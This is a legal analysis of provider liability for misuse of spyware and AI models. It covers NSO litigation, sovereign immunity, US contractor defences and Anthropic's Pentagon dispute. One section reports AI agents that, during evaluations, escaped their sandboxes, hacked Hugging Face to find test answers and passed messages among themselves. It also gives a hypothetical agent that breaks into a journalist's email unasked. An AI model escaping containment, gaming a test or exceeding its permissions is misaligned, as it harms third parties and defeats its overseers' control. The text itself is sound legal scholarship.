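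A ban is the clearest sign that the provider knew of the misuse, because someone has usually reviewed the account and reached a conclusion. It is also the best evidence that the provider wanted the misuse to stop. A court would then ask whether ending the service was enough. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, alleging that the company could have prevented it by warning police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI has said that it banned the account about eight months before the shooting but decided the case did not meet its threshold for alerting the police. The province would have had great difficulty bringing that claim if OpenAI had never reviewed the account.

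### The price of looking and of not looking

A provider's lawyers could conclude from Tumbler Ridge that monitoring can create evidence against the provider. But if the provider does not monitor, a jury in a negligence case can ask why a company selling to police forces did not look for misuse.

Monitoring is legally risky mainly for a provider that finds abuse and keeps the customer. A provider that promptly ends the abuse it finds has a good defense under each of the views, because its records show that it acted and help it establish what a reasonable company does. Cases are harder when a flag is ambiguous, the customer has a plausible explanation and cutting off the account might interrupt a murder investigation. In those cases, a provider that asks questions and records the answers would be safer than one that ignores the flag, though not entirely safe.

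A contract can determine, before any misuse happens, whether the provider will be able to see it. Some business customers pay for arrangements under which the provider keeps no record of their requests, and Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Under a negligence rule, a court would then consider whether the provider acted reasonably when it signed the contract. Agreeing not to monitor use may be reasonable when the customer has independent courts and its own inspectors, but careless when the customer is a security force with a record of torture.

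Providers that intend to monitor police customers could also do so without reading everything. The contract could require the police force to keep a log it cannot delete, and let the provider or an outside auditor open the log after a credible complaint. Pegasus already keeps such a log, but NSO has to ask for permission to read it. A careful provider would get that permission in advance.

### Break-ins during the providers' own tests

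In 2026, several AI companies' models broke into outside systems during tests run by the companies or their contractors. No customer had made a request, so these cases show which defences a provider still has when it cannot blame someone else.

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit flaws in software. The models were supposed to work in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running on the models got onto the internet and, from July 10, attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets.

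OpenAI had some warning. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system. The security team repaired the system and the tests resumed within days, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the earlier signs. On July 19, an alert led the company to investigate, and a day later it connected the activity to Hugging Face, which had announced the breach on July 16. However, California's attorney general says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

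OpenAI's own findings would help a plaintiff who sued for negligence. The company had left off protections that it gives its customers, and it later found that adding the ordinary ChatGPT setup and instructions could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. Its monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, were running on many other projects but not on these tests. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Under Learned Hand's formula, the company would struggle to defend omitting a precaution that it already had and believed would have worked.

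Google's incidents were smaller. In May, its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a hacking exercise run by a contractor, Irregular. The exercise involved a fictional company with the same name as a real one (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). In one case the model guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used login details it had found in a public repository. Irregular said the model had internet access by accident. Google's security chief, Heather Adkins, said the model stopped in all three cases, and the company called the episode "mistaken identity", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. It said it had not disclosed them earlier because it did not consider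 them examples of misalignment.

Even here, more than one company contributed to what happened. Sabin quotes a source who said that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also reached the production systems of three organisations during evaluations. Meta has disclosed a similar breach.

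Nobody appears to have sued Google over its incidents, but OpenAI has faced several official and private actions:

- On August 4, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, according to Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*.
- On September 28, Florida's attorney general asked a court to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, as part of a suit he had filed in June.
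- On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law, arguing that the company had broken the state's hacking statute. It asked for an injunction and no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".
- On November 16, California sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance.

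California's case depends on foreseeability. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants court orders, restitution and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation.

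OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That is a better argument about fairness than about liability, because a problem that other companies shared was easier to foresee. OpenAI's stronger point is that it published a detailed technical report, and that outside researchers investigated the incident and published their own. According to KQED, California's new law on frontier AI had not required OpenAI to report the breach. If courts treat such reports mainly as admissions of fault, companies that have similar incidents will publish less.

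### Intent when nobody ordered the break-in

A CFAA claim by Hugging Face against OpenAI would be less simple than it seems. Alston & Bird (2026) is certain that a person who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would be committing a crime, but the CFAA's main offences require someone to access a computer intentionally. Some provisions cover people who cause damage recklessly or by accident, but only if they broke in intentionally. When Congress adopted the intent requirement in 1986, a Senate committee explained that it wanted to exclude access that was "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless".

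Google's description of its incidents fits the first of those words, and California's description of OpenAI fits the third. A plaintiff would need another way to establish intent, and could plausibly try three.

One way to establish the company's intent is to attribute the model's apparent intent to it. According to LASST's complaint, which draws on a report by the research group METR, some agents' written reasoning described their own conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If an employee had written that during a break-in meant to help the company, the company would probably be liable, because the law attributes to an employer what its staff intend in the course of their work. American agency law reserves this treatment for people and organisations, and an influential summary of it treats a computer program as a tool. Any intent the program has therefore doesn't count, so the intent must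 come from the person using it, and nobody at OpenAI wanted the models to enter Hugging Face.

A plaintiff could instead rely on what OpenAI's staff knew, since courts can sometimes infer intent when a defendant was practically certain of the result. One team had seen agents reach the internet, and another had dealt with the outage. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine different employees' knowledge to decide what their company knew, although other courts have been wary of using that method to prove intent. Even the combined knowledge would show that OpenAI knew its agents could get onto the internet, but not that it was practically certain they would break into another company's servers.

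The argument for intent becomes stronger as incidents accumulate. If one test run in 1,000 ends in a break-in and a company performs 5,000 runs, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or over 99%. The company would be nearly certain that its tests would injure somebody. American tort law generally does not treat such certainty as intent unless the likely victim is a particular person or a member of a small group. Otherwise, a railway would be held to intend every death that its statistics predict. That rule would give much less protection to a company that kept running tests after its models had repeatedly attacked the same platform.

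State law may be easier to satisfy. LASST relies on a part of California's hacking statute that applies to anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. The wording about causing access fits a company whose agents accessed the computer. LASST also cites California's AB 316, which prevents OpenAI from blaming its agents, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. A negligence claim would not require that proof, and legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most civil suits over such incidents to take that form. British law may have a similar gap. The Computer Misuse Act of 1990 was not written to address the negligent or reckless release of a system that can cause real harm to computers, and Mishcon de Reya asks whether this should be an offence.

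The gap is just as wide when there is a customer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a man in Australia used an AI agent to seek a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer's place. He had not asked for a hack, and there is no sign that the agent's provider wanted one. Suppose the police officer asks a hosted agent only to find out who the journalist's sources are, and it breaks into her email without being told to. If he neither knew nor expected that it would, there may be no intentional intruder, no agreement to hack and no crime for the provider to have aided. The journalist could still argue that the provider was careless to release an agent that behaves this way, and that the officer was careless to leave it unsupervised.

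After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, Just Security recounts, and charged the backup driver, who had been watching a video. Police officers who set an agent to work and stop paying attention might likewise be easier to prosecute than its provider, at least where the state allows anyone to prosecute them. But if the provider has seen its agent break into accounts without being told to and keeps supplying it unchanged to the same force, another break-in would not be a surprise, and a court would have much better grounds for treating the provider's decision as deliberate.

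## Whether a state customer's immunity protects its supplier

If a foreign police force hacks a journalist's phone and she sues it in an American court, she will probably lose before anyone looks at her evidence. Sovereign immunity usually prevents one state's courts from hearing claims against another state, and the exceptions in the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA) rarely cover spyware. One exception lets people sue over a state's commercial activities, but police surveillance is not commercial. Another covers injuries and property damage in the United States, but American courts require the whole tort to happen there, as Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk (2026) explain in *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*. An American living in Maryland sued Ethiopia for infecting his computer with FinSpy, FinFisher's spyware, and lost in 2017 because part of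 the attack had taken place abroad.

The journalist can avoid these rules by suing the vendor, unless the vendor shares its customer's immunity.

### NSO's claim to act for its customers

NSO raised this defence soon after WhatsApp sued. It said that it had acted as an agent of states, and named Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico among its customers. American common law, which judges develop case by case, gives foreign officials some immunity for their official acts. In *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010), the Supreme Court held that this immunity survived the FSIA because the Act does not cover individual officials. NSO argued that the Act does not cover private companies acting for a state either, so the common law should protect them too.

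Judge Hamilton rejected the argument in 2020 because NSO had not shown that a ruling against it would enforce a rule of law against a foreign state. NSO appealed. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2021), Judge Danielle Forrest reached the same result for a much broader reason. She held that the FSIA alone determines whether an entity, as opposed to a person, has immunity. The Act's definition of a foreign state covers:

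- the state itself and its political subdivisions;
- a separate body that is an organ of the state;
- a company in which the state owns a majority of the shares.

NSO was none of these. Forrest reasoned that Congress had written a broad definition that expressly mentions corporations, so it must have meant to exclude any company outside it. NSO's reading would also have been strange, because a foreign government can lose its immunity when it does business, yet a private company selling to that government might have kept its own. Forrest added that the US State Department had never recommended this kind of immunity for a foreign private corporation.

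NSO based its claim to immunity on the nature of its work, since law enforcement is a job for states. It said that its customers chose how and when to use Pegasus, while it licensed the software and provided advice and technical support. The court did not dispute this, but held that the customers' use of Pegasus could not make NSO a state agency, because that status depends under the Act on what a company is and who owns it. A private company that sells to several governments does not become an organ of any of them by helping them use its product.

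The Ninth Circuit would also deny immunity to a private model provider that hosted a model for a foreign police force, even if the provider's engineers worked in the force's offices. A developer owned by a foreign state could claim immunity, but might lose it if the lawsuit concerned its commercial activities, such as selling access to a model.

The defence is in tension with how suppliers usually describe their role. NSO had to claim that it was acting for its customers in order to share their immunity, but it has also claimed that only they operate Pegasus in order to avoid liability. If a model provider described its hosted agent as part of a foreign police operation and its claim to immunity failed, the journalist could use that description as evidence against it.

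The Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in January 2023. The US government had recommended this, without endorsing the Ninth Circuit's rule for every private company. Other appeals courts have been more open to private defendants' claims of immunity. In 2021 the District of Columbia Circuit assumed that private entities could claim immunity under the common law, though it denied immunity to the Americans who had claimed it. In *Butters v. Vance International* (2000), the Fourth Circuit granted immunity to an American security company that had followed Saudi instructions not to give a female guard a particular post. The Ninth Circuit doubted that *Butters* is still good law, because the Supreme Court has since said that a foreign state's immunity defence must rest on the FSIA's text. An American model provider sued in Virginia, which is in the Fourth Circuit, could still cite *Butters*,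 but its argument would be plausible only if the foreign government had ordered the specific act that the journalist complained about.

### An injunction that leaves out the customers

The customers' immunity might also have helped NSO indirectly. American courts sometimes dismiss a case that would affect the interests of an absent party if immunity prevents that party from being brought in. Hamilton ruled in 2020 that NSO's customers were not required parties, because she could write an injunction that left them out.

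Hamilton did so five years later, in her October 2025 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. NSO had objected that WhatsApp's draft injunction would let her decide which surveillance techniques were permissible "for every country in the world". She answered that an injunction could not apply to governments that were not before the court, and told WhatsApp to exclude them expressly. The exclusion has some practical value, since an injunction normally also binds people who know about it and help the defendant break it.

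NSO's government customers can therefore keep using their copies of Pegasus, even to collect WhatsApp messages, without breaching the order. They can also build their own tool or buy one from Intellexa. But the order forbids NSO to develop software that interacts with WhatsApp, so customers cannot expect NSO to repair Pegasus when WhatsApp blocks a route Pegasus uses, and their copies may soon be of little use.

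Excluding the customers from the order also weakened NSO's case for keeping Pegasus available. Hamilton refused to consider any good that foreign governments did with it, because the order would not apply to them. This reasoning is not entirely convincing, since an order that stops NSO from maintaining Pegasus could interrupt a foreign murder investigation even if it does not bind the police there.

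The effect of a similar order against a model provider would depend heavily on where the model runs. If a court ordered the provider of a hosted model to keep its agents out of an email company's systems, a foreign police force using the model would lose that way into the systems as soon as the provider complied. But a copy on the force's own servers would keep working. The court could forbid the provider to send updates, but a model that can find new flaws by itself needs updates less than Pegasus does.

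### Suing the state in England

English courts have allowed spyware victims to sue the states that allegedly targeted them. Under section 5 of the State Immunity Act 1978, a foreign state has no immunity from claims over death, personal injury or damage to tangible property "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom".

Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist who lives in Britain, sued Saudi Arabia in 2019. He alleged that it had infected two of his phones with Pegasus and was responsible for a physical attack on him in London two months later. A judge refused Saudi Arabia immunity in August 2022. Its appeal ended when it failed to provide security for his legal costs, and it then stopped taking part. On January 26, 2026, Mr Justice Saini of the High Court of Justice gave judgment for Al-Masarir without a trial in *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. LBC, a British news broadcaster,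 reports damages of £3,025,662.83, including £100,500 for pain and suffering. Most of the rest was for lost earnings, because depression had ended his career on YouTube.

Al-Masarir may find it harder to collect the money than to win it. Saudi Arabia had already ignored orders to pay £150,000 and £180,000 towards his costs, and Saini thought that he would probably have to enforce the judgment outside England and Wales. A vendor that wants to keep doing business abroad cannot ignore a court as easily as a state can.

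Bahrain took its claim of immunity to Britain's highest court. Saeed Shehabi and Moosa Mohammed, two Bahraini activists living in Britain, say that Bahrain's agents infected their computers with FinSpy from about September 2011, and that they suffered psychiatric harm when they found out in 2014. Bahrain denies the allegations, according to The Jerusalem Post. The judges assumed the allegations were true in order to decide whether Bahrain was immune. The agents were probably outside Britain, and the server that ran the spyware was in Bahrain.

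The UK Supreme Court's *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026) rejected Bahrain's claim to immunity on July 27 by three votes to two. The majority held that hacking a computer in Britain is an act in Britain, wherever the hacker is. Section 5 requires "an act" there and does not say that the person responsible must be present. The majority compared the hack to an explosion caused by a drone controlled from abroad, which would violate British sovereignty as much as an explosion set off by an agent in Britain.

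Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought the majority had confused an act with its effects. In his view, an agent who types commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, even if the commands switch on a camera in London. He also found no example of a state denying immunity for an official act when the agent was outside its territory. Lord Burrows dissented because he thought the Act could and should be read consistently with a European treaty that requires the agent's presence.

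The majority has the better reading of the Act's words, though Leggatt's point about international practice may persuade courts elsewhere. The case now returns to the High Court, where Shehabi and Mohammed must prove the facts that the judges assumed. Anstis and colleagues list four more spyware claims in England, against Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda.

Neither case decides whether a supplier is liable. But if section 5 had already removed a state's immunity, its supplier would gain nothing by asking an English court to let it share that immunity. Claimants could also sue the state alongside the supplier, which would make it harder for the supplier to blame an absent customer.

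The majority said that an act in Britain can include one carried out by "automated or remote means", wording that extends easily to AI agents. If a foreign police force told an agent to break into a London journalist's laptop, the break-in would be an act in Britain even if the agent ran on American servers. If the police instead used a model in their own country to find her sources in call records they already held, the analysis would take place abroad, so the state would probably keep its immunity. To overcome immunity, she would also need to have suffered a physical or psychiatric injury, or damage to her property, because section 5 does not cover the exposure of private information alone.

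### When the supplier's own government is the customer

Many AI companies' most important state customer is their own government. The US government is also immune from many lawsuits, so people hurt by its operations often sue a contractor instead. Contractors have two main defences, and the Supreme Court discussed both in 2026.

The first comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940). The government had hired a company to build dikes in the Missouri River, and the work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The company was not liable, because the government had acted within its power in authorising the work and the company had stayed within that authorisation. The defence fails if either condition is not met.

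Detainees at a private immigration detention centre in Colorado sued GEO Group, the company that runs it. They challenged its rules requiring them to clean common areas without pay, with up to 72 hours in solitary confinement for refusing, and a separate scheme that paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO argued that *Yearsley* gave it part of the government's immunity. The Supreme Court ruled against the company on February 25 in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (available on FindLaw). Justice Kagan wrote that *Yearsley* is a defence to liability, and that a government's immunity does not pass to its contractors.

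The difference affects when a contractor can appeal. If a trial judge rejects a party's claim of immunity from suit, the party can usually appeal at once, as NSO did. A contractor that relies on *Yearsley* has to wait until the trial court has finished. An AI company could therefore have to hand over evidence about its work for an intelligence agency and go through a trial before a higher court considered the defence.

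The other defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which a Marine pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed into water. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. Under *Boyle*, federal law blocks a state-law claim over the design of military equipment if:

- the government approved precise specifications;
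- the equipment conformed to them; and
- the supplier warned the government about the dangers involved.

Two months after *GEO*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) to turn this defence into a general protection for military contractors. Winston Hencely, a soldier, suffered brain injuries when he confronted a suicide bomber at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, and the army concluded that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required. The Court voted six to three to let Hencely's negligence claims proceed, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained about.

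Justice Thomas repeated two examples from *Boyle*. A supplier generally has no defence if the government bought a stock model. It also has none if the government specified an air conditioner's cooling capacity but let the manufacturer decide how to build it, because the manufacturer could have added a safety feature without breaking the contract.

Justice Alito argued in dissent that state courts should not judge military operations. He warned that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the army, demanding sensitive documents and questioning commanders about their decisions. A trial about an AI system that had helped to choose military targets would raise the same concern. Thomas answered that Congress can protect contractors, as it has done before. In 2008, for example, it gave immunity to telephone companies that had helped with warrantless surveillance after the September 11 attacks. Congress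 could do the same for AI companies, so courts do not have to create such a protection themselves.

### What AI companies could claim

A standard commercial AI model is close to a stock product, so its provider could seldom use *Boyle*. A contract for a model that can summarise intercepted messages with 95% accuracy is more like the order for an air conditioner in *Boyle*, which specifies the cooling capacity but not the design. If the provider skipped an inexpensive test and the model named the wrong man as a terrorist, the contract would not have required that mistake.

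The provider would be in a much stronger position if the agency had specified the feature that caused the harm. Suppose a defence agency orders a model that never refuses to suggest a target, and the provider warns in writing that the model sometimes mistakes civilians for fighters. If the agency insists and the provider delivers exactly what was ordered, the case would closely resemble *Boyle*. The provider may still struggle to show that the agency approved precise specifications, because nobody can fully predict the model's behaviour. *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* adds that courts disagree about whether *Boyle* covers services, and that the Ninth Circuit has generally limited it to military equipment. A hosted model may look more like a service than equipment, and many AI companies are based in the Ninth Circuit.

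*Yearsley* fits a provider whose hosted agent carries out an operation that an agency ordered, but only if the agency had the power to order it. The provider could not rely on the order if the operation was an unconstitutional search of an American journalist's email, or if the order covered one account and the agent searched ten.

Both defences are for contractors of the US government, so a company that acted on a foreign government's order could not use either. A company that supplied a city police force would have trouble using *Boyle*, because that defence depends on specifically federal interests. The foreign-policy reasoning in *Cisco v. Doe* might still protect a company that sold to a foreign government, but only from the kinds of claim that case covered.

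### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a government may react when a supplier tries to control how the government uses its model. The Defense Department began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025 but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

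In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. On March 6 the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

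Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes, and it got opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco held that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). But on September 25 the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The court found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

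Neither ruling addresses who would be liable if the military misused Claude. At the hearing in Washington, Judge Neomi Rao, who later voted for the government, called the model "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. A plaintiff could use that description against a *Boyle* defense, to argue that no agency can approve precise specifications for a large AI model.

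### Whether keeping limits helps the provider

If a claim requires intent, limits on use, such as a ban on mass surveillance, help a provider less than one might expect. The ban is evidence that the provider did not want such surveillance, but a provider that agrees to "all lawful uses" has not agreed to unlawful surveillance either. The ban therefore adds something mainly where the surveillance is legal or its legality is uncertain, and in those cases a victim often has no good claim against the agency's supplier anyway.

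In a negligence case, a jury could treat the ban either as a sensible precaution or as proof that the provider had foreseen the danger. How much responsibility the provider had taken on would then depend on how it could enforce the ban. Anthropic's limits were only promises by the customer, whereas OpenAI runs its own safety filters for the same department. American tort law sometimes holds people liable for carelessly performing a voluntary protective task. A plaintiff could argue that this rule covers running a filter to catch domestic surveillance. The argument would be difficult if nobody had relied on the filter and it had not made the surveillance more likely.

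The contractor defences may give providers an unfortunate incentive to give in to agencies. Suppose a provider warns an agency that removing a filter is dangerous, the agency insists, and the provider removes it. If sued over the missing filter, the provider could invoke *Boyle* because the government made the decision after a warning. A provider that persuaded the agency and kept a filter of its own design could not use this defence if the filter failed. The incentive is limited because the first provider would still have no defence under *Yearsley* if its hosted agent carried out a search that the agency had no power to order, and neither defence would bind a foreign court.

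Providers still have reasons to keep their limits, even if dropping them might reduce their liability. A filter that works prevents the injury and therefore the lawsuit, and a contractual limit lets the provider stop serving an agency that breaks it. That right matters more when the customer is a foreign police force, because a private provider can rarely rely on the force's immunity and cannot use the American contractor defences. But the limits in NSO's contracts did not protect it from WhatsApp's hacking claim, and similar limits would not help a provider whose own agent breaks into a journalist's email.

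## Who can sue, where, and with what proof

The ruling that NSO could not share its customers' immunity has helped few of the people whose phones Pegasus infected. American courts have dismissed most of their cases without considering what NSO did. Berger (2026), in *Litigating Commercial Spyware*, found only one US case in which a court had ruled against NSO on the merits. The plaintiff was WhatsApp, a Californian company suing over its own servers.

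### The El Faro journalists

Staff at El Faro, an independent Salvadoran news outlet, suffered 226 Pegasus infections between June 2020 and November 2021, and the attacks intensified around its biggest stories, according to the Knight Institute's *Dada v. NSO Group*. In November 2022, the institute sued NSO in a federal court in San Francisco on behalf of the outlet's co-founder, Carlos Dada, and 17 other people. The plaintiffs wanted NSO to return and delete the information it had obtained, and to name the clients that ordered the surveillance.

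Judge James Donato dismissed the case in March 2024 under forum non conveniens, a doctrine that lets a judge decline a case that a court elsewhere is better placed to hear. In the *Order re Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), he called the heart of the dispute "entirely foreign". NSO's witnesses and documents were in Israel. All the plaintiffs had lived and worked in El Salvador except one, who was in Washington, D.C. The plaintiffs had not disputed that Israel was an adequate alternative forum. Donato reasoned that a trial in San Francisco would burden NSO more than the plaintiffs, because the city is about 7,400 miles from Israel and 2,600 from El Salvador. He also thought it made little sense to ask local jurors to sit through a long trial about events abroad.

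The journalists argued that California had an interest in stopping spyware vendors from exploiting its companies. Donato answered that Apple's lawsuit against NSO, also before him, would amply protect that interest, but Apple asked to drop the suit six months later.

In *Lizarraga v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (July 2025), the Ninth Circuit reversed Donato's decision by two votes to one. One of the plaintiffs was a US citizen and two were US residents. The majority held that Donato should have given their choice of court more weight than a foreigner's, though less than if they had lived in the district. It also held that he was wrong to fault the plaintiffs for not explaining why a trial in California would be quicker and cheaper, because NSO had to prove that the case belonged elsewhere. The majority found that he had also overlooked their allegation that NSO created Apple accounts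 and used Apple's American servers, many of them in California. Judge Bridget Bade dissented, calling the claims about Californian servers speculative. The ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

NSO then renewed its motion to dismiss, arguing that American courts have no interest in such foreign claims (MLex's *NSO Group says journalists' spyware case doesn't belong in US court* (2025)). On September 30, 2026, the district court dismissed the case again, this time for lack of personal jurisdiction. The journalists had argued that the attacks used compromised infrastructure in California, but they did not persuade the court that this gave it power over NSO (Smalley's *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (2026)).

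Donato had not decided the question of jurisdiction in 2024. The new ground is a more serious obstacle because a court without jurisdiction cannot hear a case, however convenient the location. It may also be easier to appeal, because appeals judges decide jurisdiction afresh, whereas under forum non conveniens they ask only whether the trial judge abused his discretion. The plaintiffs' lawyers said they would appeal (Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*).

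Israel has not been a promising alternative. Berger found two damages claims there by alleged Pegasus targets. A group of Mexican journalists brought one, which is stayed and under a gag order. Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi living in Canada who was close to the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi, brought the other in 2018, seeking about 600,000 shekels. A judge refused to throw his case out in 2019, but it was still in the early stages of discovery when his lawyer, Alaa Mahajna, spoke to Berger in February 2025. "Ordinary people cannot handle lawsuits like this," Mahajna said. Berger does not conclude that Israeli courts can never give a remedy. But if an American judge wants to send another plaintiff to Israel, that plaintiff has good reason to dispute that Israel is an adequate forum, which the El Faro journalists did not do.

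### Where the hacked computer was

Two other victims lost for reasons similar to those in the El Faro case. Francesco Corallo, an Italian-born casino owner living in Sint Maarten, sued NSO and Apple in California in 2022 over an attack on his iPhone. He argued that NSO had gone through Apple's Californian servers. Judge Richard Seeborg dismissed the case in September 2024 because this claim was speculative and, even if true, would not give the court jurisdiction. Corallo had no connection to California, so NSO had no reason to expect to harm anyone there.

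Hanan Elatr Khashoggi, Jamal Khashoggi's widow, sued NSO in Virginia, where she said the couple had lived. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her case in May 2025. It held that even if Pegasus had intercepted her data in Virginia, NSO "has not directed conduct at the Commonwealth" (MLex's *NSO gets dismissal of journalist's widow's Pegasus spyware case affirmed* (2025)). Her complaint did not say precisely where she had lived during the surveillance, or for how long. According to Berger, it also failed to show that NSO, rather than Saudi or Emirati officials, had targeted her. A vendor that leaves targeting to its customers can therefore argue that only they directed conduct at the state where it is sued, and can have the case dismissed before any judge considers liability.

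The main exception is Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist. She sued DarkMatter, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and three of its former executives, who had worked in US intelligence (EFF, *AlHathloul v. DarkMatter Group*, 2022). She alleges that they hacked her iPhone for the Emirati government, and that this led to her arrest in the Emirates and her torture in Saudi Arabia.

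Judge Karin Immergut dismissed Alhathloul's suit against DarkMatter for lack of jurisdiction in 2023, in a decision that The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Jurisdiction in Federal Court Over Saudi Activist's Claims Against Alleged Hackers* quotes at length. The malicious messages had passed through Apple's American servers, but they already contained the malware when they arrived, and it did nothing until it reached Alhathloul's phone abroad. Apple, not DarkMatter, had decided to put servers in the United States. Any harm to Apple's messaging system was harm to Apple, which was not a plaintiff.

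In 2025 Immergut let an amended version of the hacking claims proceed. *US judge revives Saudi activist's hacking lawsuit against UAE-based DarkMatter Group* (Dinzeo, 2025) reports that Alhathloul now relied on spying that had allegedly continued while she was in the United States, and that an appeals court had recently expanded courts' jurisdiction over foreign defendants in internet cases. When the defendants asked for permission to appeal, DarkMatter Group (2025) said the central holding was that continuously monitoring a device, or extracting data from it, can give a court jurisdiction. The case continued, and the company filed its answer to the complaint that October. Immergut dismissed the claims under the ATS, which such victims can no longer use since *Cisco v. Doe*. EFF, a digital rights group that represents Alhathloul, said no similar human rights case under the CFAA had got so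 far.

### How WhatsApp established jurisdiction

WhatsApp had to satisfy a three-part test:

- NSO committed an intentional act;
- it expressly aimed that act at California;
- it caused harm that it knew was likely to occur there.

The second part was the hardest. NSO argued that none of WhatsApp's signalling servers and only some of its relay servers were in California. It also argued that WhatsApp decided which relay server carried each message, so NSO could not have aimed at any of them.

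Unlike the phone owners, WhatsApp had a record of the 43 transmissions NSO sent through WhatsApp's Californian servers. Judge Hamilton compared such a transmission to "breaking and entering" a server in the state. But the record did not show how the WIS, NSO's modified app, had chosen a server. NSO said that the WIS worked like the ordinary WhatsApp app, and WhatsApp could not check this without the source code. As a sanction over the missing code, Hamilton treated NSO's use of Californian servers as deliberate. In *Insurance Corp. of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinee* (1982), the Supreme Court had approved a similar use of sanctions to establish jurisdiction.

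NSO pointed out that other judges had dismissed similar suits. Hamilton replied that the "key distinction" seemed to be the plaintiffs' citizenship or residence, since WhatsApp and Meta were American companies based in the Northern District of California. That does not explain the later cases well, because Alhathloul's claims survived even though she is a foreigner, and the El Faro plaintiffs lost even though they included an American. The location of the plaintiff's own hacked phone or server fits the results better. WhatsApp's servers were in California, and Alhathloul's phone was in the United States for part of the alleged surveillance. Corallo's phone was outside the United States, and most of the El Faro phones were in El Salvador.

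The pattern also reflects who holds the evidence. A phone owner who says an attack passed through a Californian server is usually guessing, because only the platform and the vendor have the records. Judges then dismiss the allegation as speculative, and the case ends before discovery can test it. A sanction like Hamilton's can help only a plaintiff whose case reaches discovery.

### Code that vendors withhold

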